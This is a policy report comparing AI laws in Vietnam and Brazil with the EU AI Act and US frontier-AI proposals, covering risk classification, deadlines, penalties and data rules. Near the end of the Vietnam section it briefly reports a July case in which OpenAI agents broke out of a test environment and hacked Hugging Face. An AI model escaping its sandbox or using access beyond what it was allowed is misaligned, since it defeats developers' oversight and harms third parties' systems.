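# AI rules in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Singapore and ASEAN

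## The European and American models, and the states between them

Vietnam, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are working out rules for artificial intelligence, and none has simply copied the rules of Europe or the United States. The European approach, known as the Brussels model, is a single binding law for the whole economy that grades AI by risk and imposes duties and fines. The American approach, or Washington model, has no general federal AI law and relies on companies, existing statutes, the individual states, export controls and trade policy.

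The five countries' AI rules vary a good deal so far. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in late 2025. Brazil's AI bill has stalled, and regulators are acting without it. India has no AI law but has binding rules for online platforms and firms that handle personal data. Indonesia has ethics guidance and a presidential regulation that is still unsigned, while Singapore prefers voluntary frameworks backed by testing. ASEAN issues guidance that is not binding on its members.

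Most of these countries buy far more AI than they build. Venture investment in AI from 2015 to 2024 came to $594 billion in the United States, $275 billion in China and $75 billion in the EU, according to the OECD chapter *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*. Singapore drew $12.7 billion and Indonesia $1.6 billion. The firms whose products reach people in Jakarta or Hanoi are therefore mostly regulated first by other governments, so this section begins with the European and American rules.

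### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. It regulates most AI according to what a system is for, not how it works. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect only on 2 December 2026.

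High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have heavy duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, judging loan applications and identifying people at a distance. The provider (the firm that builds or supplies the system) must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, has lighter duties. Below this level, providers and deployers of chatbots and deepfakes mostly just have to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, and the remaining systems face almost no obligations.

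General-purpose models fit badly into a scheme that sorts AI by use, because they can do many tasks and other firms build their own systems on them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

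A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk". Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the tier. Providers in the tier have to test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A firm knows how many operations it has used before any testing, but the number is only a rough proxy for a model's ability, since better training methods get more ability out of the same computing power.

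The law's "systemic risk" overlaps with "frontier risk", a term from the wider policy debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk means the severe harm they might do, for example by helping with biological or cyber attacks or by escaping human control. Systemic risk also covers large effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

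The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as lawyers at the firm Cooley point out. A company in Bengaluru that sells a CV-sorting tool to a German employer therefore has the same duties as a rival in Berlin. The top fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, up from €30 million or 6% in the 2021 draft. Most other breaches, including those by model providers, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

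National authorities enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models and the systems that developers build on their own models.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. The two European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament records that by October 2026 they had published one of the standards firms need.

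| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
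| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Even then, a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date will be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Assessments differ on how much the EU gave away. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who had long thought the high-risk requirements excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels gave itself more time. Lawyers at Steptoe stress how much of the Act is unchanged, above all the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models. These views are compatible, and together they matter to anyone abroad who is thinking of copying the Act, because no company has yet had to comply with its largest part, the high-risk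 regime.

### The American position in December 2026

The United States has no general federal AI law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement in Congress on what to do about AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI proposals that were under consideration in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of it would not take effect for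 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and contains no binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics have moved. The July version, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and supported by Trahan, was meant to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version lacks Obernolte's name, and like the other two it leaves stronger state laws in force.

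Most binding American AI rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. New York followed with its RAISE Act that December.

The White House relies more on requests than on orders. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). An accord with industry followed in September, and the vice president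 praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

But the voluntary American approach has been getting firmer. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that coordinates federal AI policy, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. If they are right, the American model is less hands-off for the handful of frontier companies than its reputation suggests, even though Congress has not legislated.

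American policy affects other governments mostly through controls on hardware. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also cover chips that pass through other countries. The United States can also use trade negotiations to influence foreign digital rules.

### How European rules travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article to describe how law can spread without anyone imposing it, and she expanded on the idea in a 2020 book. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined what this might mean for the AI Act, then still a draft, and distinguished two forms of the effect.

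In the de facto form, firms apply the rules outside Europe themselves. A multinational that faces a new EU rule first decides whether to keep selling in Europe. If it stays, it can sell one compliant product everywhere or keep two versions, and the rule spreads when two versions cost more than one. That is more likely when the European market is large, when customers will not leave over a somewhat more expensive or plainer product, and when compliance changes something early in development, so that two versions need separate engineering.

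The EU's data protection law of 2018, the GDPR, has affected firms outside Europe. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with it, which put pressure on Australian software firms with no European customers of their own. But companies don't always extend European protections to users elsewhere. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only outside Europe.

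In the de jure form, governments copy the text. The OECD describes Vietnam's AI law, for example, as inspired by the EU Act, though with more weight on national sovereignty and control of data. Siegmann and Anderljung see several ways this can happen. A government may think the European text is good. It may meet the same ideas in international standards bodies, or hear from multinationals that already comply and want their local rivals to bear the same cost. Or the EU may offer something in return, as it did when Japan raised its privacy standards and received a decision that lets personal data flow there from Europe. The AI Act offers no such reward, which removes one reason to copy it.

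Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the Act, above all the high-risk requirements, would spread both through companies following them outside Europe and through other governments copying them. They thought copying was most likely in places smaller than the United States and China, where trade with Europe matters and no large domestic AI company would object. Several of the states covered here fit that description fairly well. However, the forecast was based on the 2021 draft, and the postponement makes the spread through companies less likely for now, because a firm that need not build a compliant high-risk product for Europe until December 2027 has little reason to sell one in Brazil before then. Siegmann and Anderljung also acknowledge that when a foreign law resembles the European one, it is hard to tell whether the government copied it or was responding to the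 same need.

### Middle powers, and the law they already have

A middle power is a state that is less powerful than the United States or China but can still influence international rules. Brazil and Indonesia fit this description well. India is almost too powerful for the term, since it has nuclear weapons, the world's largest population and one of its largest economies. Singapore is a less obvious fit because it has only about six million people, but it has influence through its money and expertise. According to the OECD, it received 80% of all AI venture funding in ASEAN from 2015 to 2024, and in 2023 it ranked seventh in the world for AI patents per head. The term does not apply to ASEAN itself, which is an association of states.

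Comparing these governments requires distinguishing hard law, which a court or regulator can enforce, from soft law, which is guidance that nobody is obliged to follow, such as an ethics code or a model framework. Soft law can still have effects, for instance when a ministry writes a guideline into its purchasing contracts. But the two are easy to blur. The OECD puts Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia together in its most advanced class of AI policy, for which countries can qualify with either voluntary guidelines or binding statutes. A regulator can act against a company for breaking the Vietnamese law, but not merely for disregarding Malaysia's guidelines.

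A country without an AI law often still regulates AI through its data protection law. Many AI systems learn from personal data or make decisions about people, and a privacy statute applies to both even if it doesn't mention AI. The GDPR requires firms to process data fairly, to collect no more than they need and to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Clearview AI is an American company that lets police search for a person's face among photographs scraped from social networks. Hamburg's data protection authority found its conduct illegal under the GDPR years before the AI Act existed, though it issued only a narrow order.

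Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count of 145 countries with comprehensive data privacy laws by 2021. So a country with no AI act may still have a regulator with power over AI companies, and may have had one for years. Some governments also require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country, known as data localisation, which can determine where an AI service runs.

The regimes could develop in three ways. They could become more alike, but using the same term, "risk-based", would not be enough. They would also have to impose similar duties on similar firms and be able to enforce them. They could grow apart, each following its own politics, industry and alliances. Or some could become havens where companies place work that stricter rules would hinder elsewhere, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. One country may well do more than one of these at once, for instance by copying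 Europe on personal data while leaving the most capable models unregulated.

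## Vietnam: a binding AI law and state control of data

Vietnam is the only one of these states with a general AI law in force. The National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Decree 142, which contains most of the practical procedures, followed on 1 May, and a list of high-risk systems followed on 15 August.

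Vietnam's AI law requires roughly the same paperwork as the EU AI Act, and lawyers in the region often describe it as a local version of that act. But the two laws differ on which systems count as dangerous, and Vietnam has almost no rules for general-purpose models. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces a separate set of rules on data. Its maximum fines for mishandling personal data are far higher than any now attached to the AI law.

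### Which text is in force

The law was drafted quickly, and summaries of abandoned drafts still circulate. An early version had four risk tiers, whereas the final law has three, plus a separate list of prohibited acts. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), an October draft, exempted training, research, development and testing that stay wholly inside an organisation. The final law exempts only activities that exclusively serve national defence, security or cipher work (secret communications). The law therefore covers a company that trains a model in its own laboratory in Hanoi, but the company has few duties at that stage because most begin only when a provider is about to put a system into service.

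Law firms have also disagreed about whether the new AI law replaces the AI chapter of an older statute, the Law on the Digital Technology Industry, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the older AI provisions continue to apply, while Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* states that the new law replaces them. The second reading is correct because Article 33 of the AI law annuls the whole AI chapter, Chapter IV, two months after it took effect, along with four smaller provisions. The rest of the older law, on semiconductors, digital assets and industrial support, remains in force.

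### How a provider classifies its own system

A provider has to grade its own system by risk before anyone uses it. Article 9 of the law describes the grades broadly. A high-risk system could do significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk.

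Decree 142 makes this more like a checklist. Nam Dương sets out the wording of Article 6 in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column in the newspaper Lao Dong. The provider first checks the prime minister's list, and any system on it is high-risk. A system not on the list is medium-risk if it meets the decree's description of medium risk, and low-risk otherwise.

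Loan-scoring software sold to banks is on the list only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer separately approves the loan, and the loan amount reaches a threshold that the State Bank sets. If a credit officer has to approve each loan, the software is not on the list. If it also never deals with the public, it is probably low-risk, and the firm selling it has nothing to file.

The medium tier is harder to define because it depends on whether a system can confuse, influence or manipulate users. The Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, in *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this test "broad and not clearly defined". It expects companies to judge case by case whether a system impersonates people, talks to users directly or supplies content to the public. The test is also somewhat circular. Article 11 already requires providers to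 make sure users know they are interacting with AI, so a chatbot that complies is less likely to fool anyone, yet a chatbot is the obvious example of a medium-risk system. The decree excludes some systems, including tools for internal use, office software, purely technical editing, and AI in games, films and art.

Providers of medium- and high-risk systems compile a dossier before launch. The law firm briefing *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (Tilleke & Gibbins, 2026) lists the dossier's contents as the system's purpose, its setting, the people it affects, its main input data and the measures against risk. Providers generally need not hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data, and they can reuse documents that meet international standards.

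The provider then declares the result to the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal, which automatically issues an identification code. The ministry does not approve the system at this stage. Afterwards, officials inspect high-risk systems periodically, monitor medium-risk ones through reports and samples, and look at low-risk ones mainly after incidents or complaints. If they find a false declaration, they can order a new classification or suspend the system.

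The portal had still not opened by 5 June 2026, and Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the government had announced no formal alternative. The delay was awkward for firms whose systems were already running on 1 March. They had to send the ministry a notice with a transition plan by the end of June, according to the law firm Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, and were supposed to do so through the portal.

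### The high-risk list

The list was still missing when most of the legal commentary on the decree came out. It appeared on 30 June as the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It names 46 systems in six sectors:

| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Self-driving vehicles, traffic signals, air traffic control |
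| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Automatic decisions on who receives state support |
| Education | 3 | Automatic exams, monitoring of pupils' behaviour |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Automatic lending and high-value transactions |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public interest civil cases |

Twenty-five of the transport entries, more than half of the entire list, concern aviation, including tasks as specific as allocating boarding gates and refuelling aircraft. The list does not cover chatbots or hiring, which is one of the central cases in Europe. Many entries describe things that public bodies or airport operators would run themselves, so the list constrains the Vietnamese state at least as much as foreign technology companies.

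Most entries also apply only where the machine acts without human approval. This limit is defensible, since a person who checks each decision can catch errors, but it also makes the rules easy to avoid. A bank can escape the high-risk rules by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends, and the wording on lending requires "independent approval" without specifying how carefully the clerk must check.

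Providers of listed systems have much the same duties as under the EU Act, including a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements) before use. For 40 of the 46 systems, the provider may do the assessment itself. The other six need a certificate from a registered outside body. Four make automatic decisions in ethnic and religious affairs, one is a surgical robot that works without a professional confirming each adjustment, and one is the judicial identification system. In May, the Vietnamese firm VCI Legal wrote in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to do such assessments.

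Public agencies that operate high-risk systems must also publish impact assessments, except for state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer, such as a hospital using a surgical robot, must compensate the victim. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if their contract allows it.

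None of the high-risk deadlines has passed yet. Listed systems running by 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Systems that begin operating in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027. All these systems may keep operating until their deadlines unless officials find a risk of serious damage. So although Vietnam legislated after the EU, most of its high-risk duties will take effect about nine months before the EU's equivalents, unless Vietnam postpones them as the EU did.

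### Labels, incidents and foreign firms

Some duties apply at every tier. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must visibly label content that imitates a real person's face or voice or recreates a real event, and must tell the public when other AI content could mislead them about what is authentic. According to VCI Legal, these marking and labelling duties began on 1 May with no grace period. Technical touch-ups, internal use, controlled research, and translations and summaries that keep the original meaning are exempt.

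The law defines a serious incident as one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to people, property, rights, public order or critical systems. The provider must send a first report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent or uncontrolled, and within five working days otherwise, with a follow-up 15 days later. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer reports. The time limit starts when the firm confirms the incident. A report is not an admission of fault. These terms are more lenient than the government first planned, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

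Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. For the six systems that require outside certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there, so very few foreign firms will have to set up either. The AI law does not require a foreign company that offers a general chatbot to open an office in Vietnam.

The law may not even cover such a company. It applies to foreigners "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam", and Atsumi & Sakai point out that the decree leaves open whether this includes a supplier that serves Vietnamese customers entirely from abroad. Tilleke & Gibbins found the same uncertainty about local presence. The EU Act is clearer, because it applies once a company places a system on the European market.

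### Systems are covered, models mostly are not

Article 6 of the decree limits classification to AI systems and excludes AI models "except in cases where the model is used as a component" of a particular system. A model is the trained network, such as a large language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A system is a product built around a model, such as a customer service assistant.

A Vietnamese startup that builds a tutoring app on a foreign model must therefore classify the app. The law does not require the company that trained the model to classify it, test what it can do, secure its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against theft, or give the startup the documentation needed to judge risk. The EU Act requires the documentation, and for models in its stricter tier it also requires the testing and security. Viet An Law warns startups that adding a foreign model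 to a product can change the product's risk level, so a startup may be responsible for a component it cannot inspect.

A developer that releases model weights for anyone to download would also have nothing to file, as long as it does not supply a product as well. The same would be true of a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own staff, because the decree excludes internal tools from the medium tier and the high-risk list includes nothing like them. The law has no computing threshold like Europe's and no category of systemic or frontier risk.

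Some provisions narrow this gap slightly. The law defines "developer" to include those who design and train models, and Article 12 makes developers responsible for safety and for handling serious incidents. A developer whose system causes such an incident must act urgently to fix, suspend or recall the system, and must tell the authorities. Officials can also demand training data and logs during an inspection. These provisions mostly help after something has gone wrong. These priorities may be reasonable for a country that trains no frontier models, and the practical loss today is perhaps small. The gap would matter more if a large developer moved training or internal testing to Vietnam.

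The law mentions general-purpose models as something for the state to build. It lists foundation models and language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages among the infrastructure the government should fund.

### Penalties under the AI law

Violations of the AI law can lead to administrative or criminal penalties and to compensation, but the law contains no schedule of fines. Article 29 leaves the administrative amounts to the government. An earlier draft linked fines to revenue, as Europe does, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*. The firm also noted that fines would need a separate sanctions decree before they could be enforced.

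The science ministry has since drafted penalties for the digital technology industry. Organisations could be fined up to 200 million VND (about $7,600), according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. Officials could also revoke licences and suspend operations for up to 24 months. A suspension would do far more harm to a large company than the fine. None of the law firms' briefings on the AI law records a fine or suspension under it so far, but this is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be, because the high-risk deadlines are still ahead.

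### Data: where the large fines are

Two data laws also apply to AI companies. The Data Law, in force since July 2025, covers data of all kinds and singles out "important" and "core" data, meaning data that bears on security, the economy or public order. It lets the state demand data without the consent of the people concerned in emergencies and disasters, to counter threats to national security, and to prevent riots or terrorism. The Personal Data Protection Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to the European GDPR. It gives people rights to know about, access and delete their data, and it requires firms that process personal data with AI to classify that processing by risk, as Lao Dong's *Processing personal data with AI must be classified by risk level* explains.

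A company that processes personal data must file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of starting. If it sends personal data abroad, it must file another assessment within 60 days of starting the transfer. The transfer rule is important for AI because most leading models run on servers outside Vietnam. A Vietnamese insurer that feeds customer records into a model hosted in the United States is sending personal data abroad, so it must file a transfer assessment even if the AI law treats its software as low-risk. Decree 142 lets such a firm use its personal data assessment in place of the AI classification dossier or as part of it.

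The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) puts numbers on the personal data law. Ministers issued it in August at the proposal of the Ministry of Public Security. Its maximum fines for organisations are:

- 10 times the proceeds for buying or selling personal data;
- 5% of the previous year's revenue for breaking the rules on transfers abroad;
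- VND 3 billion (about $114,000) for other violations, which also serves as the cap where the two formulas above give a lower figure.

A company with revenue of $1 billion could thus face a fine of up to $50 million over a transfer. The decree applies to foreign firms that provide cross-border services and to foreign organisations directly involved in processing Vietnamese citizens' data. Officials may also suspend a firm's operations for up to two years, order it to give up its profits from the violation, and expel foreign nationals. They have one year to bring a case.

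Fines under the Data Law would be small by comparison. A draft decree the ministry released for comment would impose fines of up to 80 million dong ($3,040) for failing to file a transfer assessment, according to MLex's *Vietnam releases draft sanctions decree under Data Law* (2025), and up to $7,600 for transfers of core and important data that could affect defence and security. The ministry justified tougher rules by citing investigations that found hundreds of people and organisations selling personal data, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam may fine data violators up to $7,600* (2026).

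### Sovereignty, the sandbox and the fund

The AI law has a full chapter on national AI sovereignty, which has no counterpart in the EU Act. "Important" AI applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure, and the prime minister decides which applications these are. Depending on that list, the rule could become a strong form of data localisation or cover only a few government services. "National" infrastructure includes facilities that private companies build, so the servers need not be owned by the state.

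The state will also collect training data in a National Database on AI at the National Data Centre, a facility of the Ministry of Public Security. Nhan Dan's *Artificial intelligence included in the list of 20 national databases* reports that a March 2026 decision made an AI database one of 20 official national databases. Companies may voluntarily contribute data and receive incentives for it.

To attract firms, the law offers a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company can test a system with some obligations reduced or waived. The rules sort trials into three levels. At the lower two levels, provincial governments approve trials within a single province, and central ministries approve those that cross provincial borders. Level three covers systems that use data such as state secrets or sensitive personal information, or that connect to critical information infrastructure.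 Only the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, can approve these trials. A health chatbot that learns from patients' records would probably need its approval rather than the science ministry's.

Participants can receive some protection from civil, criminal and administrative liability, but only within the approved limits of the trial. Trần Anh Tú, a deputy director at the science ministry, said in Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) that a certificate does not entitle a firm to launch the product afterwards. But good results can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce later duties.

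The law also provides for a National AI Development Fund outside the state budget, which may accept more risk than ordinary public spending. According to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*, it is to be set up in 2026–2027. Small firms and startups are to receive free sample dossiers, vouchers for computing power and data, and help with the cost of conformity assessments.

### Does the law copy Europe?

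Rajah & Tann Asia wrote that the law has "much of the concepts lifted" from the EU Act. A comparison of the two texts partly supports this.

| Matter | EU AI Act | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Machine-based, with varying autonomy, inferring outputs from inputs | Almost the same words |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, conformity assessment | The same duties, in less detail |
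| What counts as high-risk | Safety components of regulated products, and listed uses such as hiring, exams and credit | 46 narrowly described systems |
| Reading pupils' emotions in class | Banned, apart from medical and safety uses | Allowed as high-risk, after the provider's own assessment |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all providers, with a stricter tier for systemic risk | No classification of the model itself |
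| Research and development | Exempt before a product reaches the market | No exemption in the final law |
| Compensation for victims | No rule in the Act | The deployer of a high-risk system pays first |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | No amount in the law |

The shared definition is weaker evidence of copying than the other similarities, because the OECD recommends a very similar one and many governments borrow from it. Borrowing from the OECD is a less likely explanation for the matching high-risk duties, the roles of provider and deployer, and the mix of self-assessment and outside certification. Vietnamese drafters clearly drew on the European text.

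Vietnam's AI rules differ from Europe's mostly in how they treat state power. Europe's bans protect people from the state as well as from companies, for example by prohibiting social scoring. Vietnam's prohibited acts include deception, exploiting vulnerable people, obstructing human control, and fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, but not social scoring. Its high-risk list includes systems that infer a person's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures. Vietnam allows these systems if they have a certificate, while Europe forbids them when they draw the inference from biometric data such as faces.

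### Worries about discretion, and the government's answer

About half of the law's 35 articles end with a clause that leaves the details to the government. The prime minister can change the high-risk list without going back to the National Assembly, which makes the list easy to update but also easy to use against a particular sector or firm. The law does not define "security" in the exemption. Under the law, explanations to officials need not reveal source code, but Article 31 requires officials to keep confidential any source code and algorithms they receive, so the drafters evidently expected officials to receive some.

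Companies' lawyers have mostly complained about vagueness, citing the medium-risk test, the law's reach over foreign suppliers and the lack of assessors. Baker McKenzie, writing about the draft, also reported that global firms were concerned about inconsistent enforcement. The government has addressed some of these complaints in the details by tying high risk to a closed list, giving firms longer to report most incidents and letting them withhold their most valuable secrets from the dossier. It has done less to limit its own discretion, and the courts play little part in the scheme.

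The government's position is that existing rules are enough for the most capable AI models. In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development, reporters asked the science ministry for its view. According to Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026), the ministry's research institute replied that Vietnam's approach resembled the European Commission's and that the AI law keeps humans in control and legally responsible. The institute added that a single incident does not prove that AI in general has escaped human control, referring to a July case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the developer platform Hugging Face.

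The institute is right that one case does not prove a general loss of control. But the law it was defending fits the case poorly, because the agents were running in a developer's own evaluation, not in a product on the market. If this had happened in Hanoi, Article 12 would probably have required the developer to shut the system down and notify the authorities. Neither the law nor the decree would have required the developer to assess beforehand whether the model could break out.

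## Brazil: a rights-based bill that has stalled, and the regulators that act without it

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, exactly a year before Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law. (Some summaries misdate the Senate vote to 2025.) The bill is still not law. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, held hearings on it in 2025 and kept postponing a vote in 2026. A new Congress takes office in February 2027.

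In the meantime, companies that use AI in Brazil answer to bodies that existed before the bill: the data protection authority, the electoral court, the medical council and the telecoms agency. Each can enforce rules in its own area, but none can grant the general right that the bill would give Brazilians to know when an AI system affects them and to challenge its decisions.

### How the Senate reached its text

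A commission of jurists spent a year on the first draft, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes how the bill changed in committee. Zanatta and Rielli work at Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the draft and campaigned for the bill, so they know the text well but are not neutral.

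Many companies had wanted a short law of general principles with no risk categories. The bill kept risk categories, but companies won other changes. In mid-2024 senators dropped the plan for a single new AI regulator. In November the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes (the member responsible for the committee's text), removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, as the National Confederation of Industry had asked. Shortly before the vote he also cut most of the language on "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what circulates online. A new article leaves the regulation of online content, including AI that moderates or recommends it, to separate legislation.

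These concessions won broad support for the final text, including from the banking federation, the São Paulo industry federation, a digital rights coalition and many well-known artists. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators who voted against the bill, although the law firm briefing *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (TozziniFreire, 2026) calls the Senate's approval unanimous. The record also shows that the full Senate changed only some wording in Article 44 of the committee's text.

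### Banned and high-risk uses

The bill sorts AI by use, as the EU Act does. The highest tier, "excessive risk", covers uses for which nobody may develop or deploy AI. These include manipulating people into harming themselves or others, exploiting vulnerable groups, producing child abuse material, social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons.

The bill would bar police from using live facial recognition in public places except in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission, to find victims and missing people, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to carry out arrest warrants. The exception for warrants is wide, because looking for wanted people is an ordinary reason to scan a crowd. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the police provisions throughout 2024.

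The high-risk list has 12 entries. Most resemble uses that EU law treats as high-risk, such as hiring and firing, school admissions, access to welfare and other essential services, medical diagnosis, border control, and helping judges establish facts. Brazil adds self-driving vehicles by name. Most entries apply only if the system has real influence on the result or poses a significant danger, so a program that only files CVs would not count as high-risk. Regulators could add uses later.

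The bill's ban on predicting crime overlaps with its list of high-risk systems, which are legal. The bill prohibits systems that assess a person's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will offend, but the high-risk list includes systems that let administrative authorities predict violations from individual profiles. A tax office that scores people for likely fraud could argue that its system is high-risk rather than banned, and a court would have to decide where the boundary lies.

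### Rights and impact assessments

The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk level, the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and to protection from discrimination. That protection would cover indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage.

People affected by high-risk systems would have more rights. For example, a job applicant rejected because a company's software gave her a low score could ask for a free explanation in plain language, contest the result and request that a person review it. The company could withhold trade secrets from the explanation, and the bill ties all these rights to "the state of the art in technological development". That phrase may matter a great deal for systems built on large neural networks, because their developers often cannot explain a particular output.

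The main duty on companies is the algorithmic impact assessment. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the developer or the "applicator" (the bill's term for a deployer) must weigh its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, plan measures against the risks and judge whether those measures work. Companies may choose their own method but must publish the conclusions, leaving out trade secrets, in a form that later regulation would define. The bill also encourages, but in most cases does not strictly require, a separate "preliminary assessment" in which a company grades its own system.

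### General-purpose models, liability and fines

The bill defines general-purpose systems much as Europe does, and developers would have to check before release whether their systems carry "systemic risk". If so, they would have to document their tests and the remaining risks, publish a summary of the training data and give usable documentation to firms that build on the systems. The bill has no computing threshold like Europe's, so regulators would have to work out which models qualify.

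The bill defines systemic risk as significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights. Help with a biological attack could fit that wording, since it threatens lives, but senators were clearly thinking about harms such as discrimination and disinformation. They also weakened this part late on, in the December text, by removing a clause that would have required every developer of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial launch.

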